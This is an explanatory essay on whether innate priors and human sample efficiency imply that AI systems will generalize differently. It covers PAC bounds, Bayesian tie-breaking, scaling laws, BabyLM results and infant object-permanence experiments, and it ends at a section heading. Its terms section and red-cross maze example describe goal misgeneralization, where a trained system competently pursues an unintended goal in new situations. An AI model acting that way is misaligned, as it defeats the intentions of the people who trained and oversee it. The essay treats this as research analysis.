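# What human sample efficiency from innate priors implies for AI generalization

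## The argument from infant learning to machine behaviour

People learn many things from far less data than machines need. One long-standing explanation is that infants do not start from nothing: evolution equips them with expectations about objects, physics and other agents, and with those in place a few examples go a long way. Some researchers draw a further conclusion about artificial intelligence. If a learner's built-in assumptions shape what it takes from its data, they should also shape what an AI system does in situations that its training did not cover, including which goals it pursues there. Laid out in steps, the argument runs like this:

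1. People need far less data than machines to reach the same level of performance.
2. Innate priors, the expectations that come from evolution, are part of the reason.
3. Where the data leave several hypotheses open, a learner's inductive bias settles which one it adopts.
4. Machines have other inductive biases than people.
5. So machines will behave differently from people in situations unlike their training, and may pursue different goals there.

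The parts of this argument come from separate literatures. Sinz and colleagues, in *Engineering a less artificial intelligence* (2019), argue for much of steps 3 and 4. They write that systems with different architectures or learning rules generalize differently even when trained on the same data, and that artificial networks often learn patterns that hold only in the training set. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a research roadmap, attributes people's robustness in unfamiliar conditions to the brain's architecture and learning algorithms, and recommends humans as a model for safer machines. The introductory site AISafety.info extends the argument to goals. Its writers want AI systems to have an inductive bias towards human values because a superintelligent system would probably meet conditions unlike its training data.

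People also make systematic errors when they extrapolate. *How Can We Characterize Human Generalization* (2025) describes three ways in which people apply knowledge to new cases (simple rules, similarity to familiar objects, and abstract rules), and it does this largely by examining their mistakes.

### The terms

A learner is more sample-efficient if it needs less data or experience to reach a given level of performance. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens (words or word fragments) of language by adulthood, while developers train leading language models on tens to hundreds of trillions.

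A prior is how plausible a learner finds each hypothesis, or candidate rule, before it sees new data. A cat owner who hears a crash in the kitchen at night thinks the cat is a far more likely cause than a burglar, and that prior comes from experience. An innate prior comes from evolution instead. If a baby expected a ball that rolls behind a sofa to go on existing, and had never had the chance to learn this, the expectation would be an innate prior. The cognitive scientist Griffiths, in *Bayesian models as tools for exploring inductive biases*, warns against reading every prior as innate. A prior reflects everything that affects how plausible a learner finds a hypothesis, including data from other domains and limits on working memory.

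Psychologists who defend innate priors often refer to core knowledge, a proposed set of early, domain-specific systems for representing objects, agents, number and space. Much of the evidence comes from two methods. The violation-of-expectation method compares how infants or models respond to possible and impossible events, such as a ball stopping at a wall and a ball passing through it. In controlled rearing, experimenters raise an animal or train a model so that they know everything it has seen.

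Patel doubts the strong version of step 2, that evolution did for people what training on trillions of tokens does for a machine. The human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, of which 1 to 2% codes for proteins, while leading models take up terabytes. He thinks evolution more probably found good settings for learning and good loss functions (the quantities that learning tries to reduce). The blog essay *The Trap of the Three Buckets* (2026) calls even that comparison misleading, because a genome directs a process of growth that also depends on the environment. Its example is a child who sees one dog and then recognizes others, after years of learning about objects, faces and movement. These objections don't rule out innate priors, but they make it harder to credit them with the whole gap in sample efficiency.

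Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one hypothesis over others that fit the data equally well. Gordon and Desjardins quote the computer scientist Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition, "any basis for choosing one generalization over another", other than consistency with the examples. For example, a visitor who finds a museum shut on two Mondays concludes that it closes on Mondays rather than only on those two dates, though both rules fit. A prior is one way to express such a preference in numbers, but a learner can also have the preference simply because of how it works, without containing any such numbers.

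Pretraining is the first, broad stage of training, before developers adapt a model to particular tasks. A situation is out-of-distribution when it is unlike those in training, as snow is for a driver who has practised only in summer.

Goal generalization concerns which goal a trained system pursues in situations its training did not cover. Suppose a child gets dessert whenever the dinner plate is empty. The child may have learned "eat your dinner" or "make the plate empty", and nobody can tell which until there is another way to empty the plate, such as feeding a dog under the table. If the child then reliably feeds the dog, that resembles goal misgeneralization, in which a system that behaved well in training competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations. Brown and Young (2026) also stress in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* that competence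 is part of the definition. A driver used to summer roads who skids on snow lacks the skill for the new conditions but still has the same destination. Step 5 therefore makes two claims, and evidence that machines behave oddly in new situations supports only the weaker one.

### How a prior saves data

In *Quantifying the inductive bias in concept learning* (1986), the computer scientist Haussler showed how to measure a learner's bias by the range of hypotheses it considers, and proved that a stronger bias, meaning a narrower range, lowers the number of examples that suffice for learning. His learners had to work out concepts such as "red triangle" from objects with many attributes, most of them irrelevant. For a learner that picked the most specific description consistent with the examples, the number of examples needed for his guarantee grew at least in proportion to the number of attributes.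 Preferring the consistent description with the fewest terms slowed that growth to the logarithm of the number of attributes.

When the learner considers a finite number of hypotheses, the guarantee takes a simple form, which *Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory* (2024) credits to Haussler:

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

In this formula, m is the number of examples, |H| is the number of hypotheses, ε is the error rate the learner will tolerate, and δ is the tolerated chance that an unlucky set of examples misleads it. A hypothesis with an error rate above ε is correct on one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and on all m examples with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such hypotheses, so the chance that any of them is correct on all m examples is at most |H|e^(−εm). Requiring this bound to be at most δ and solving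 for m gives the formula.

Suppose the learner accepts a 5% error rate and a 5% chance of exceeding it, so ε = δ = 0.05. With 2^20 hypotheses, about a million, ln|H| is 13.9 and ln(1/δ) is 3.0, so the learner needs (13.9 + 3.0)/0.05, or about 340, examples. A learner whose prior rules out all but 2^5 = 32 of those hypotheses needs about 130 examples.

Ruling out more than 99.99% of the hypotheses cut the data needed by a factor of only 2.6, because the formula uses the logarithm of their number. A learner would have to start with roughly 2^9,400 hypotheses to need a thousand times as many examples as the learner with 32. That number is enormous, but not absurd for a network with billions of adjustable weights. The formula gives a number of examples that is always enough, so a particular learner may need fewer.

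*Monotonic Learning in the PAC Framework* (2025) gives two conditions for the formula to hold. The class of hypotheses must contain one that makes no errors, and the examples must be independent random draws from the same distribution later used to measure the error. If a prior has ruled out the correct rule, the first condition fails and the smaller figure does not apply. The second condition matters more here, because the formula does not cover cases from outside that distribution.

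A prior can reduce the data a learner needs without ruling out any hypothesis. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, use a related bound in which ln(1/P(h)) replaces ln|H|, where P(h) is the prior probability of the hypothesis the learner selects. The learner needs more examples to reach a hypothesis that is less probable under the prior, but it can still reach it.

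The saving also shrinks as data accumulate. Griffiths demonstrates this by fitting noisy points from a quadratic function with straight lines, quadratics, and eighth-degree polynomials, which can bend many times. With 10 points, the eighth-degree polynomials fitted the noise and produced very different curves from one sample to the next, while the quadratics stayed close to the true function. With 100 points, there was little difference between the two. The straight lines could not match the function with any amount of data.

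### How a prior breaks ties

More data do not always weaken a prior. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, shows when they do:

P(h|d) = P(d|h) P(h) / Σ P(d|h′) P(h′)

P(h) is the prior probability of hypothesis h. P(d|h), the likelihood, is the probability of the data d if h is true. P(h|d), the posterior, is the probability of h given the data. The sum runs over all the hypotheses and makes the posteriors add up to one. It cancels out when we compare two hypotheses, so the new odds are the old odds times the ratio of the likelihoods.

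Suppose an agent, a program that acts in an environment, always gets its reward for reaching a red cross. It may have learned "seek red" or "seek crosses", and its prior favours "seek crosses" by 4 to 1. Every example is a red cross, which is equally probable under both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds are still 4 to 1 after a million examples. If the agent then has to choose between a blue cross and a red ring, its training favours neither, so the choice depends on its prior. Brown and Young, who trained agents on coloured shapes in mazes, make the same observation about pairs of objects that an agent has never met together. In their experiments, shape tended to influence the agents' choices more than colour did.

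A single different example would have shifted the odds, which a million identical ones could not do. Suppose the agent had once found its reward at a red ring with a blue cross in view, and that such signals are right nine times in ten. The likelihood ratio would then be 9 to 1 for red, and the odds would move from 4 to 1 for crosses to 9 to 4 for red. Step 3 of the argument therefore applies only while the data do not separate the hypotheses. Developers can vary the data, but they cannot vary every feature against every other, since they would first have to think of them all.

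The arithmetic is idealized, because a neural network does not keep a list of hypotheses with their odds. Training may leave it with something between two hypotheses, such as a bias towards anything red or cross-shaped that is strongest for red crosses. Griffiths points out that one can still interpret many learning algorithms, including those for neural networks, as having a prior over the functions they can express.

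The example also shows a gap between steps 4 and 5, because different biases produce different choices only when they rank the open hypotheses differently. A person who favoured shape by 4 to 1 and a machine that favoured it by 3 to 2 would both lean towards the blue cross.

### Why the two jobs can come apart

Saving data and breaking ties are different abilities, though they can look alike. A learner saves data on problems like those it has already met, whereas the ties that matter for step 5 arise where it has no data.

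AISafety.info gives the example of someone who logs their energy level at various times over a couple of days, joins the points with straight lines, and extends the outermost lines in both directions. Near the logged points, the graph is a decent approximation despite using little data. Further out, the line keeps falling, although a person's energy rises and falls with the day. More measurements improve the middle of the graph but not the ends.

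Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, produced a sharper version in neural networks. They used meta-learning, which trains a network on many small tasks to find starting weights that let it learn the next task quickly. They cite an earlier experiment in which a network with such weights learned new linguistic rules from 100 examples, while the same architecture with random starting weights needed roughly 20,000.

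In one of their own tests each task was to infer a remainder function (the remainder after division by 7, for instance) for whole numbers below 100, from noisy samples. The networks practised with divisors from 1 to 20 and then faced divisors from 21 to 40. These are the errors of one type of network, an LSTM, after it had seen samples for all 100 numbers and taken a single training step:

| Starting weights | Mean squared error, divisors 1–20 | Mean squared error, divisors 21–40 |
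|---|---|---|
| Meta-learned | 0.018 | 112.8 |
| Random | 4.3 | 37.6 |

The learned prior cut the error more than two-hundredfold on familiar divisors but tripled it on unfamiliar ones. With this many samples and one training step, the same reversal occurred in all seven combinations of architecture and input format that Bencomo and colleagues tried. The prior kept a clear advantage, however, when it was learned from odd divisors and tested on even ones, so that the new tasks lay between the old ones.

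This is not quite a tie like the red-cross case, because the samples covered every number in the range and so singled out the right function. A network with learned weights still drew curves like those in its earlier training. A strong prior had overridden good evidence, at least for a learner limited to one step. This suggests a limit on what steps 1 and 2 of the argument can prove. Evidence that innate priors let infants learn from little data is evidence about how much data a learner needs. A machine could match people's sample efficiency and still generalize the other way from the red-cross training, or it could need a million times more data and generalize exactly as people do.

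### No learner without a bias

Building a learner that has no bias and follows only the data would not avoid the problem, because such a learner could not generalize. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain why with an example about oatmeal. On each of three mornings, somebody predicts whether breakfast will be tasty, knowing only how it was on the previous days. There are 2^3 = 8 possible histories. Any method of prediction, such as always predicting "tasty", makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. This is true even of a method that predicts a good bowl after two bad ones. If all eight histories are equally likely, every method is right half the time on average.

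David Wolpert proved general versions of this result in the 1990s. If every rule a learner might have to find is equally likely, then all learning algorithms do equally well on average on cases outside their training data. The result depends almost entirely on the assumption of equal likelihood, which implies that the cases a learner has seen contain no information about the cases it hasn't. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, and they see no reason to accept that assumption.

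Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, treats the uniform distribution over problems as a tool for proving things about other distributions, and in effect denies asking anyone to believe that real problems follow it. He concludes that an algorithm's performance depends on how well it is "aligned" with the problems it actually meets.

A weaker statement still holds without the assumption. For any method that goes from data alone to conclusions, there is some situation in which it does badly and another such method does well. Sterkenburg and Grünwald take the sound core of the theorems to be that every such method has an inductive bias, which fits some situations and not others. They add that many standard algorithms also take a set of hypotheses to search as input, so the person running the algorithm chooses the bias openly.

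That is enough to support step 3 but not step 2. Goldblum and colleagues argue against a common reading of the theorems, that each kind of problem needs its own specially tailored assumptions, which would favour the core knowledge view. They work with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given piece of data. Real data usually have a short description, whereas almost all uniformly random data do not, and neural networks are biased toward data with short descriptions. This bias appears even in language models with random weights. It also carries across domains. Convolutional networks, designed for images, generalized well on tables of advertising clicks and airline delays that the experimenters had rearranged into pictures. One broad bias toward simplicity may therefore be enough for many kinds of problem. Finding out whether infants have something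 more specific would take experiments on infants.

### Where a bias comes from

Architecture is the most visible source of a network's priors. A convolutional network applies the same small filters all over an image, so what it learns about a shape in one corner helps it recognize the same shape in another. Bencomo and colleagues gave networks five examples of each of 20 handwritten characters and had them classify new examples. Starting from random weights, convolutional networks got 74% right and transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, got 12%. Starting from weights meta-learned from earlier tasks, they got 95% and 90%, so the earlier data nearly made up for the difference in design. When the earlier data came only from ancient alphabets, the convolutional networks fell to 90% and the transformers to 55%, so design still mattered when the new task was less like the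 earlier ones.

Earlier data can even give a network a bias that researchers have chosen. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2023), McCoy and Griffiths write down the prior they want as a probability model, draw many artificial languages from it, and have a network meta-learn from those languages. The network is then biased toward languages of that kind. Pretraining on ordinary text plausibly instills biases in the same way, except that nobody has specified the prior.

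The training method also contributes. For example, a penalty on complicated solutions makes a flexible network favour simple ones until the data require more complexity. The role of reward is less straightforward, because a child who touches a hot stove may learn to avoid that stove or may learn that heat burns, and the pain is the same either way. According to *The Trap of the Three Buckets*, reward marks the event as important, but the lesson that carries over to candles and steam is a causal rule. Such a rule is part of a world model, a learned model that predicts how a situation will develop, including the effects of actions. But past rewards can also leave a lasting bias. In Brown and Young's mazes, preferences from a first stage of training persisted after a second stage with a different goal.

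This variety of sources complicates step 4. Brains and transformers differ in design, but comparing their designs does not show how either will break a given tie, because much of a network's bias comes from earlier learning. A model with none of a baby's innate priors might still pick up some human preferences from pretraining on human writing. In humans, the origin of the bias matters less than step 2 suggests. A child who learned in the first few months of life how objects behave would break later ties the same way as a child born with that knowledge.

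## How much less data people need than machines

The gap between people and machines looks widest in language. Patel's figure of 200 million words by adulthood assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour over roughly 105,000 waking hours. The size of the gap depends on which training total one uses for the models. Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times the human total and 200 trillion is a million times, so the "close to a million fold" difference in *The data black hole at the center of AI* is at the top of the range.

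The human total may be lower than that. *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models via Implicit Structure* (2023) cites an estimate by Gilkerson and colleagues that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year. At that rate, an 18-year-old has heard 36 to 126 million words, not counting anything read. In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, the psychologist Frank (2023) estimates that the models receive 10,000 to 100,000 times as much language data as children. Frank suggests that the difference may be explained by the concepts children already have, the sights and sounds that accompany the words, and the way people talk with children and respond to them. Only the concepts could be innate priors, and children may have learned many of those before learning to talk.

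None of these ratios holds performance constant. A leading model has learned law, chemistry and dozens of languages, which nobody does from 200 million words. But most adults can cook in a stranger's kitchen, a skill no machine has gained from text. The ratios therefore mix differences in how efficiently people and models learn with differences in what and how much they learn.

### Whether childhood counts as practice

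Driving is a cleaner case because people and machines learn roughly the same skill. Patel writes that a teenager needs about 20 hours of practice. In the 2026 essay *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap*, Samuel Knoche objects that people "are fine-tuned on driving after a roughly two decade-long pretraining run". Knoche attributes most of the gap to unfair comparisons, such as those between an experienced human and a network that starts from random weights.

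Counting childhood as training raises the teenager's total from 20 hours behind the wheel to about 93,000 waking hours over sixteen years, some 4,700 times as many. Patel argues that the teenager is still three to four orders of magnitude more sample-efficient than Waymo and Tesla. The arithmetic bears this out for Tesla, whose customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its self-driving software. At 30 miles an hour, that is 330 million hours, or 3,600 times the teenager's waking life. Waymo's roughly 200 million autonomous miles come to only about 70 times, though Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles. Both figures measure how much driving the companies had, which may be more than they needed.

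Critics of Knoche's accounting reasonably answer that if childhood is just pretraining, a general-purpose learner given the equivalent of 18 years of videos, books and virtual worlds, plus 30 hours of driving, should become a competent driver. Nobody has done this, although it would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla did. Knoche accepts that some algorithmic ideas are still missing, especially about how to train a world model that transfers to new tasks. But he doubts that this approach would be so easy even with the right algorithm, partly because the resulting network would be too big for a car's computer.

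### How much a child sees

Words are a small part of what a child takes in. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, estimated in 2024 that a four-year-old has received far more data through the eyes than a language model gets from text. He multiplied 2 million optic nerve fibres by 10 bytes per second and 16,000 waking hours, which gives about 1,150 terabytes. That is about 57 times the 20 terabytes in a training set of 10 trillion tokens at 2 bytes each.

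The weak link is the 10 bytes per second. Researchers who recorded from the retinas of guinea pigs estimated that a human retina sends about 10 million bits per second through its roughly one million fibres. That is 10 bits per fibre, where LeCun had assumed 80. The two eyes also see much the same scene, so the second adds far less than the first. Knoche's essay allows 20% for it and extends the estimate to age 12:

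| | LeCun's assumptions | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Fibres per eye | 1 million | 1 million |
| Bits per second per fibre | 80 | 10 |
| Multiplier for two eyes | 2 | 1.2 |
| Bits per second, both eyes | 160 million | 12 million |
| Total by age 12 | about 4,000 terabytes | about 300 terabytes |

Text corpora have since grown, and the largest training set for an openly released model now holds about 40 trillion tokens, or 80 terabytes at 2 bytes each. This reduces the 12-year-old's lead to a factor of 4. The lead rises to 15 if one counts only the information in the text, about 4 bits per token, because much of any sentence is predictable from the rest. Applying the corrections to LeCun's original four-year-old gives 86 terabytes, about the same as the 80 terabytes of stored text.

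So on this accounting a child uses data no more efficiently than a language model, but the result depends heavily on the unit. Patel also estimates sensory input at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, which would still be far less data than the models receive. A hundred billion tokens spread over 18 years is about 260 per waking second. The retinal estimate is 12 million bits per second, so each of these tokens would have to carry about 46,000 bits, compared with 4 for a token of text. Nobody knows the right way to convert sensory input into text tokens. Much of what reaches the eye is also repetition. A child who stares at a wall for ten minutes receives 900 megabytes at the retinal rate and learns very little from it.

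Patel points out that blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else. If intelligence came from the number of bits people take in, blindness should severely reduce it, because vision accounts for almost all the bits in these estimates. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an essay on making networks learn more as brains do, gives a more guarded account. It says deaf and blind people are much worse at language tasks, but their fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, often remains normal.

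This is strong evidence against explaining human intelligence by the volume of visual data, but weaker evidence against explaining it by sensory experience in general. Blind people learn about objects and space through touch, sound and movement, and deafblind people still handle things and find out what happens when they drop them. A few bits from a well-chosen action may be more useful than a million bits from looking at a wall. Patel also claims that deaf people who sign and read take in far less than 200 million words, but signing is language too, and the post doesn't measure how much language they take in.

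Another possible explanation for the gap is that children can explore and ask questions, whereas a model in pretraining can't choose its text. In theory, a learner that picks its own examples can need exponentially fewer of them. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* considers whether this alone could explain the whole gap, but objects that the things children choose to look into don't seem especially informative.

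### Whether bigger models would close the gap

Brains may need less data because they are bigger. Patel compares about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, with a guess of 5 trillion parameters, or adjustable weights, in a leading model. Larger models do learn more from each token. How much more follows from a formula that DeepMind researchers fitted to over 400 training runs in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), known as the Chinchilla paper after the model it introduced:

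L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, and A, B, α and β are fitted constants.

Training takes computing power roughly in proportion to N × D. On a fixed budget, then, 1% more parameters means about 1% less data. The extra parameters lower the loss by α percent of A/N^α, and the missing data raise it by β percent of B/D^β. The developer has found the best split, called compute-optimal, when the two changes cancel out:

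α · A/N^α = β · B/D^β

At that point A/N^α equals (β/α) · B/D^β, so the two terms together come to (1 + β/α) · B/D^β. Now suppose the developer can have unlimited parameters for free. The term A/N^α vanishes, and a smaller dataset D′ gives the same loss as before if

B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) · B/D^β

Solving for the saving gives

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With the original constants, α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849, the saving is a factor of 8.5. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early, and its corrected values, 0.3478 and 0.3658, give 7.1. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fits the formula to runs on a different collection of web text, with both exponents at 0.353, and the saving is again 7.1. A brain-sized model, with twenty times as many parameters (Patel's ratio of synapses to weights), would save a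 factor of only about 4.

The formula adds the effects of size and data as if they were independent. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) show in *Skaling* that they are not, and that the formula is inaccurate when a model is very large or very small for its data. They instead raise the sum of the two terms to a power k. This changes little here, because k cancels out of the derivation. The exponents they fitted to their two main sets of training runs give savings between 2.6 and 8.6.

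The assumption of a compute-optimal starting point matters more. It fits Patel's guesses of 5 trillion parameters and 100 trillion tokens, which make 20 tokens per parameter, about the optimum that Besiroglu and colleagues calculate. But developers often train small models on far more data than that, because small models are cheaper to run. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on 2,000 tokens per parameter would see 16 trillion tokens. By the corrected formula, a model of unlimited size could match it with about 90 billion, or 175 times fewer. That number is rough, because the formula is least reliable when a model has so much data for its size. Some of the apparent inefficiency of machines evidently comes from developers' choice to use more data so that models can be smaller. Even so, 90 billion tokens is 450 times what a person takes in by adulthood.

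The formula also describes models trained in the usual way, and developers have had so much data that they had little reason to use it carefully. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied how well models can learn when data is scarce but computing power is not. They limited their models to 200 million tokens of web text, which happens to be Patel's figure for a human upbringing. Repeating the text and enlarging the model helped only up to a point, after which the models began to memorize. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

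Two changes fixed this. The first was to strengthen weight decay, a penalty on large weights, to as much as 30 times the usual setting. Bigger models then reliably outperformed smaller ones. The second was to train several models separately and average their predictions. Extrapolating to unlimited model size and an unlimited number of models, Kim and colleagues estimate that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much data to match the result. For the five 1.4-billion-parameter models they trained, the factor was 3.75. In *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), by the company Q Labs, an ensemble trained on 100 million tokens matched a standard model trained on a billion.

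Weight decay is an inductive bias, but it contains no knowledge of objects, agents or grammar. Gains like these therefore make the gap in sample efficiency weaker evidence for innate knowledge of the world, though a 5- or 10-fold gain is small compared with a 50,000-fold gap.

### Machines on a human budget

Giving a machine about as much experience as a person gets and measuring how well it does is a fairer test than dividing totals. Famous game-playing programs had far more experience than that. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, learned from about 18 years' worth of recorded human games and then, by Knoche's estimate, played against itself for the equivalent of 13,300 years.

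The Atari 100k benchmark limits a program to about two hours of play on each of 26 video games. Researchers rescale the scores so that random play gets 0 and the human baseline gets 1. *EfficientZero V2* (2024) reports a mean of 2.43 and a median of 1.29 for its program, which learns a world model of each game, tries out moves in it before acting, and re-evaluates past experience with the improved model. MuZero, an earlier program that also planned with a learned model, had a mean of 0.56 with the same amount of play. Better algorithms produced the gain without built-in knowledge of game objects such as ladders and enemies.

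The averages hide a very uneven record. The program beat the human score in 15 games and lost in 11. Two of its victories, Breakout and Demon Attack, make up over 40% of the mean. Some of the extremes are:

| Game | Random play | Human | EfficientZero V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 400.1 |
| Demon Attack | 152 | 1,971 | 22,774 |
| Asterix | 210 | 8,503 | 61,810 |
| Seaquest | 68 | 42,055 | 1,974 |
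| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 100 |
| Freeway | 0 | 29.6 | 0 |

The program does best at fast games that reward good reactions every few seconds, and worst at games where rewards are rare and finding one takes long exploration or planning. People may do well at the second kind because they already have ideas about what doors, keys and enemies are for. The program has no such ideas, and it gained almost nothing from two hours of Private Eye.

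There is also some dispute about what the two hours measure. They cover only play in the real game, but the program can also rehearse inside its world model for as long as computer time allows. Counting this rehearsal as experience gives a much larger total. Real play is the right measure for an engineer with little data and plenty of computing power, but it is less clearly right for a comparison with people, because nobody knows how much rehearsal a brain does. Knoche gives about a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged version of this program, with a few ordinary additions, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. That would be nearly 900 times a teenager's 20 hours, but much less time than the teenager has been alive.

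For language, the BabyLM Challenge has set a similar limit since 2023. As *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) explains, competitors train models on fewer than 100 million words, or fewer than 10 million in a smaller track, and the models are then tested on skills that include grammar. At 2 to 7 million words a year, a child would need 14 to 50 years to hear 100 million words and one and a half to five years to hear 10 million, so only the smaller track corresponds to a young child's experience.

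The training imitates childhood only loosely in other ways too. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) reports that only 39% of the text in the first year's collections was language a child might encounter, and much of the rest came from sources such as Wikipedia. The current rules, as given in *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), set no limit on computing power and allow a model to go through its text ten times, whereas a child hears most sentences once.

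The results so far favour general improvements in training over imitating children. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that the most consistent gains in the first round came from changes to architecture, training objective, text preparation and settings. Ordering the material deliberately, such as putting easy sentences first, brought a significant improvement in only one case. The next round added a track with images, to imitate a child who sees what people are talking about, but no entry in that track beat the organizers' baselines. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) also reports a strong correlation between computing power and performance, even with so little text. The 2025 winner on language tasks in the 10-million-word track was a model that fills in hidden words and adjusts during training which words to hide. For the fourth round, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes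 Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) adds Dutch and Chinese to English, which should show whether methods tuned on one language work on others.

The failure of images to help models learn language is a problem for the view that children learn it quickly because they can see. It may only mean that current models are bad at connecting pictures with words. A model that did learn language faster with images would be better evidence for this view than any comparison of how much data children and models take in.

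### Three different quantities

Much of the disagreement arises because people use "sample efficiency" to mean three different things. The first is lifetime data, which is everything a learner has taken in since it started from nothing. The second is the data it needs to learn one new skill, given what it already knows. The third is the number of examples a language model needs in its prompt to adapt without any change to its weights.

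Patel's 200 million words are lifetime data, while the teenager's 20 hours are data for one new skill. Comparing those 20 hours with all the miles a self-driving company has collected therefore sets data for a new skill against something close to a lifetime's data. To avoid this mismatch, the master's student Prinster (2019), in *On sample efficiency in artifical and biological agents*, designed a comparison that puts both people and networks through an initial learning stage before measuring how fast they learn the task.

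The gap can be much smaller when researchers compare people and machines on equal terms as they learn a new skill. Huber (2024), in *Comparing Supervised Learning Dynamics*, followed people and image-recognition networks as they learned the same task and found that they were about equally data-efficient. But the networks first picked up features specific to the training images and only later did well on new ones, whereas people seemed to generalize from the start. This is one visual task, so it does not settle how much data new skills require in general, and Patel thinks that even pretrained models need far more examples than an educated person.

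Developers can also use much more data than a model needs to learn a new skill. Kim and colleagues gave a pretrained model extra training in mathematics. With the usual settings and 73 billion tokens, it averaged 39.2% on three tests. An ensemble of eight such models, trained on 4 billion of those tokens with repetition and smaller batches, averaged 40.6%.

When learning from a prompt, models often need as little data as people do. A leading model can often use an invented notation immediately after seeing one example, or an unfamiliar piece of software after reading its documentation, because pretraining has already taught it what notations and software are like. Years of earlier learning similarly help a child recognize dogs after seeing only one. The child may have heard 20 million words by then, while the model has read tens of trillions. We can't tell from how few new examples either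 of them needs how much of that earlier knowledge was innate.

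## What infants expect of objects

Psychologists looking for innate priors study infants, because anyone old enough to drive or play a video game has already learned a great deal. The best-known account of their findings is core knowledge, which the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke has worked out since the 1980s. In *Core Knowledge*, Spelke and Kinzler (2007) argue that people have a small number of separate systems on which later skills and beliefs build. They reject both a single general-purpose learning system and a great many specialized ones. Spelke, in *Précis of What Babies Know*, also discusses how infants understand people as social beings.

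The system for objects comes down to a few principles:

- Cohesion: an object stays in one piece and keeps its boundaries as it moves.
- Continuity: an object moves along a connected path, so it can't vanish in one place and turn up in another.
- Solidity: one object can't pass through another.
- Contact: objects move together if and only if they touch, so one can't push another from a distance.

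Researchers group these principles differently. In 1994 Spelke treated solidity as part of continuity, and the psychologist Renée Baillargeon later argued in *Innate Ideas Revisited* that continuity and cohesion both follow from a single principle of persistence. On either view, the principles apply only to physical objects. Shadows often break them. A shadow can jump from the floor to a wall, and two shadows that meet don't block each other. Spelke also notes that cohesion plays no part in early reasoning about number, and that even very young children accept that a set can consist of unconnected things.

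### The drawbridge experiment

The psychologist Jean Piaget concluded that infants don't think of a hidden object as still existing until they are about nine months old, because younger infants don't try to lift a cloth off a toy they want. But lifting a cloth to grasp a toy means combining two actions, which infants also start to do at about nine months. Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, therefore designed a test that required only looking.

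The experiment started with habituation, repeating an event until an infant loses interest in it. Each infant sat on a parent's lap and watched a wooden screen swing up from the floor like a drawbridge, through 180 degrees, until it lay flat on the far side, and then swing back. A trial ended when the infant looked away for two seconds or had looked for two minutes. The experimenters repeated the event until the infant's looking time over three trials was half or less of what it had been over the first three. This took seven trials on average.

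Next, the experimenters put a bright yellow box behind the screen, where the infant could see it until the rising screen hid it. In the possible event, the screen swung through 120 degrees, reached the box and came back. In the impossible event, it swung through the full 180 degrees, as though the box had gone, then came back to reveal the box intact. The experimenters created this illusion with a one-way mirror and a second display that was identical but had no box. When the first screen touched the box, an experimenter switched the lights, and the infant saw the second screen complete the swing. The habituation trials used the same switch so that infants would get used to the slight flicker.

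The impossible event thus repeated a movement that the infants had already grown bored with, while the possible event showed a new one. Infants who cared only about how the screen moved should have looked longer at the possible event. But the 21 infants, whose average age was five months and 12 days, looked longer at the impossible event in all three pairs of trials, whichever event came first. A difference this large would occur by chance about four times in 10,000.

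The infants might have just preferred larger swings. To check this, Baillargeon and colleagues showed another 22 infants the same two movements with the box beside the screen, out of its path. These infants had no overall preference. The control was imperfect, though, because those who saw the 180-degree swing first looked longer at it in the first pair of trials. The researchers also analysed the two experiments separately and did not test directly whether the preference was stronger in the first experiment.

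If this interpretation is right, the infants expected both that the box was still there and that the screen couldn't go through it, because the impossible event is surprising only to someone who expects both. The experiment can't show where those expectations came from, since five-month-olds have already had time to learn. Researchers have turned to animals such as newborn chicks to study that question, because they can control the animals' experience from the start.

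### Solidity before gravity

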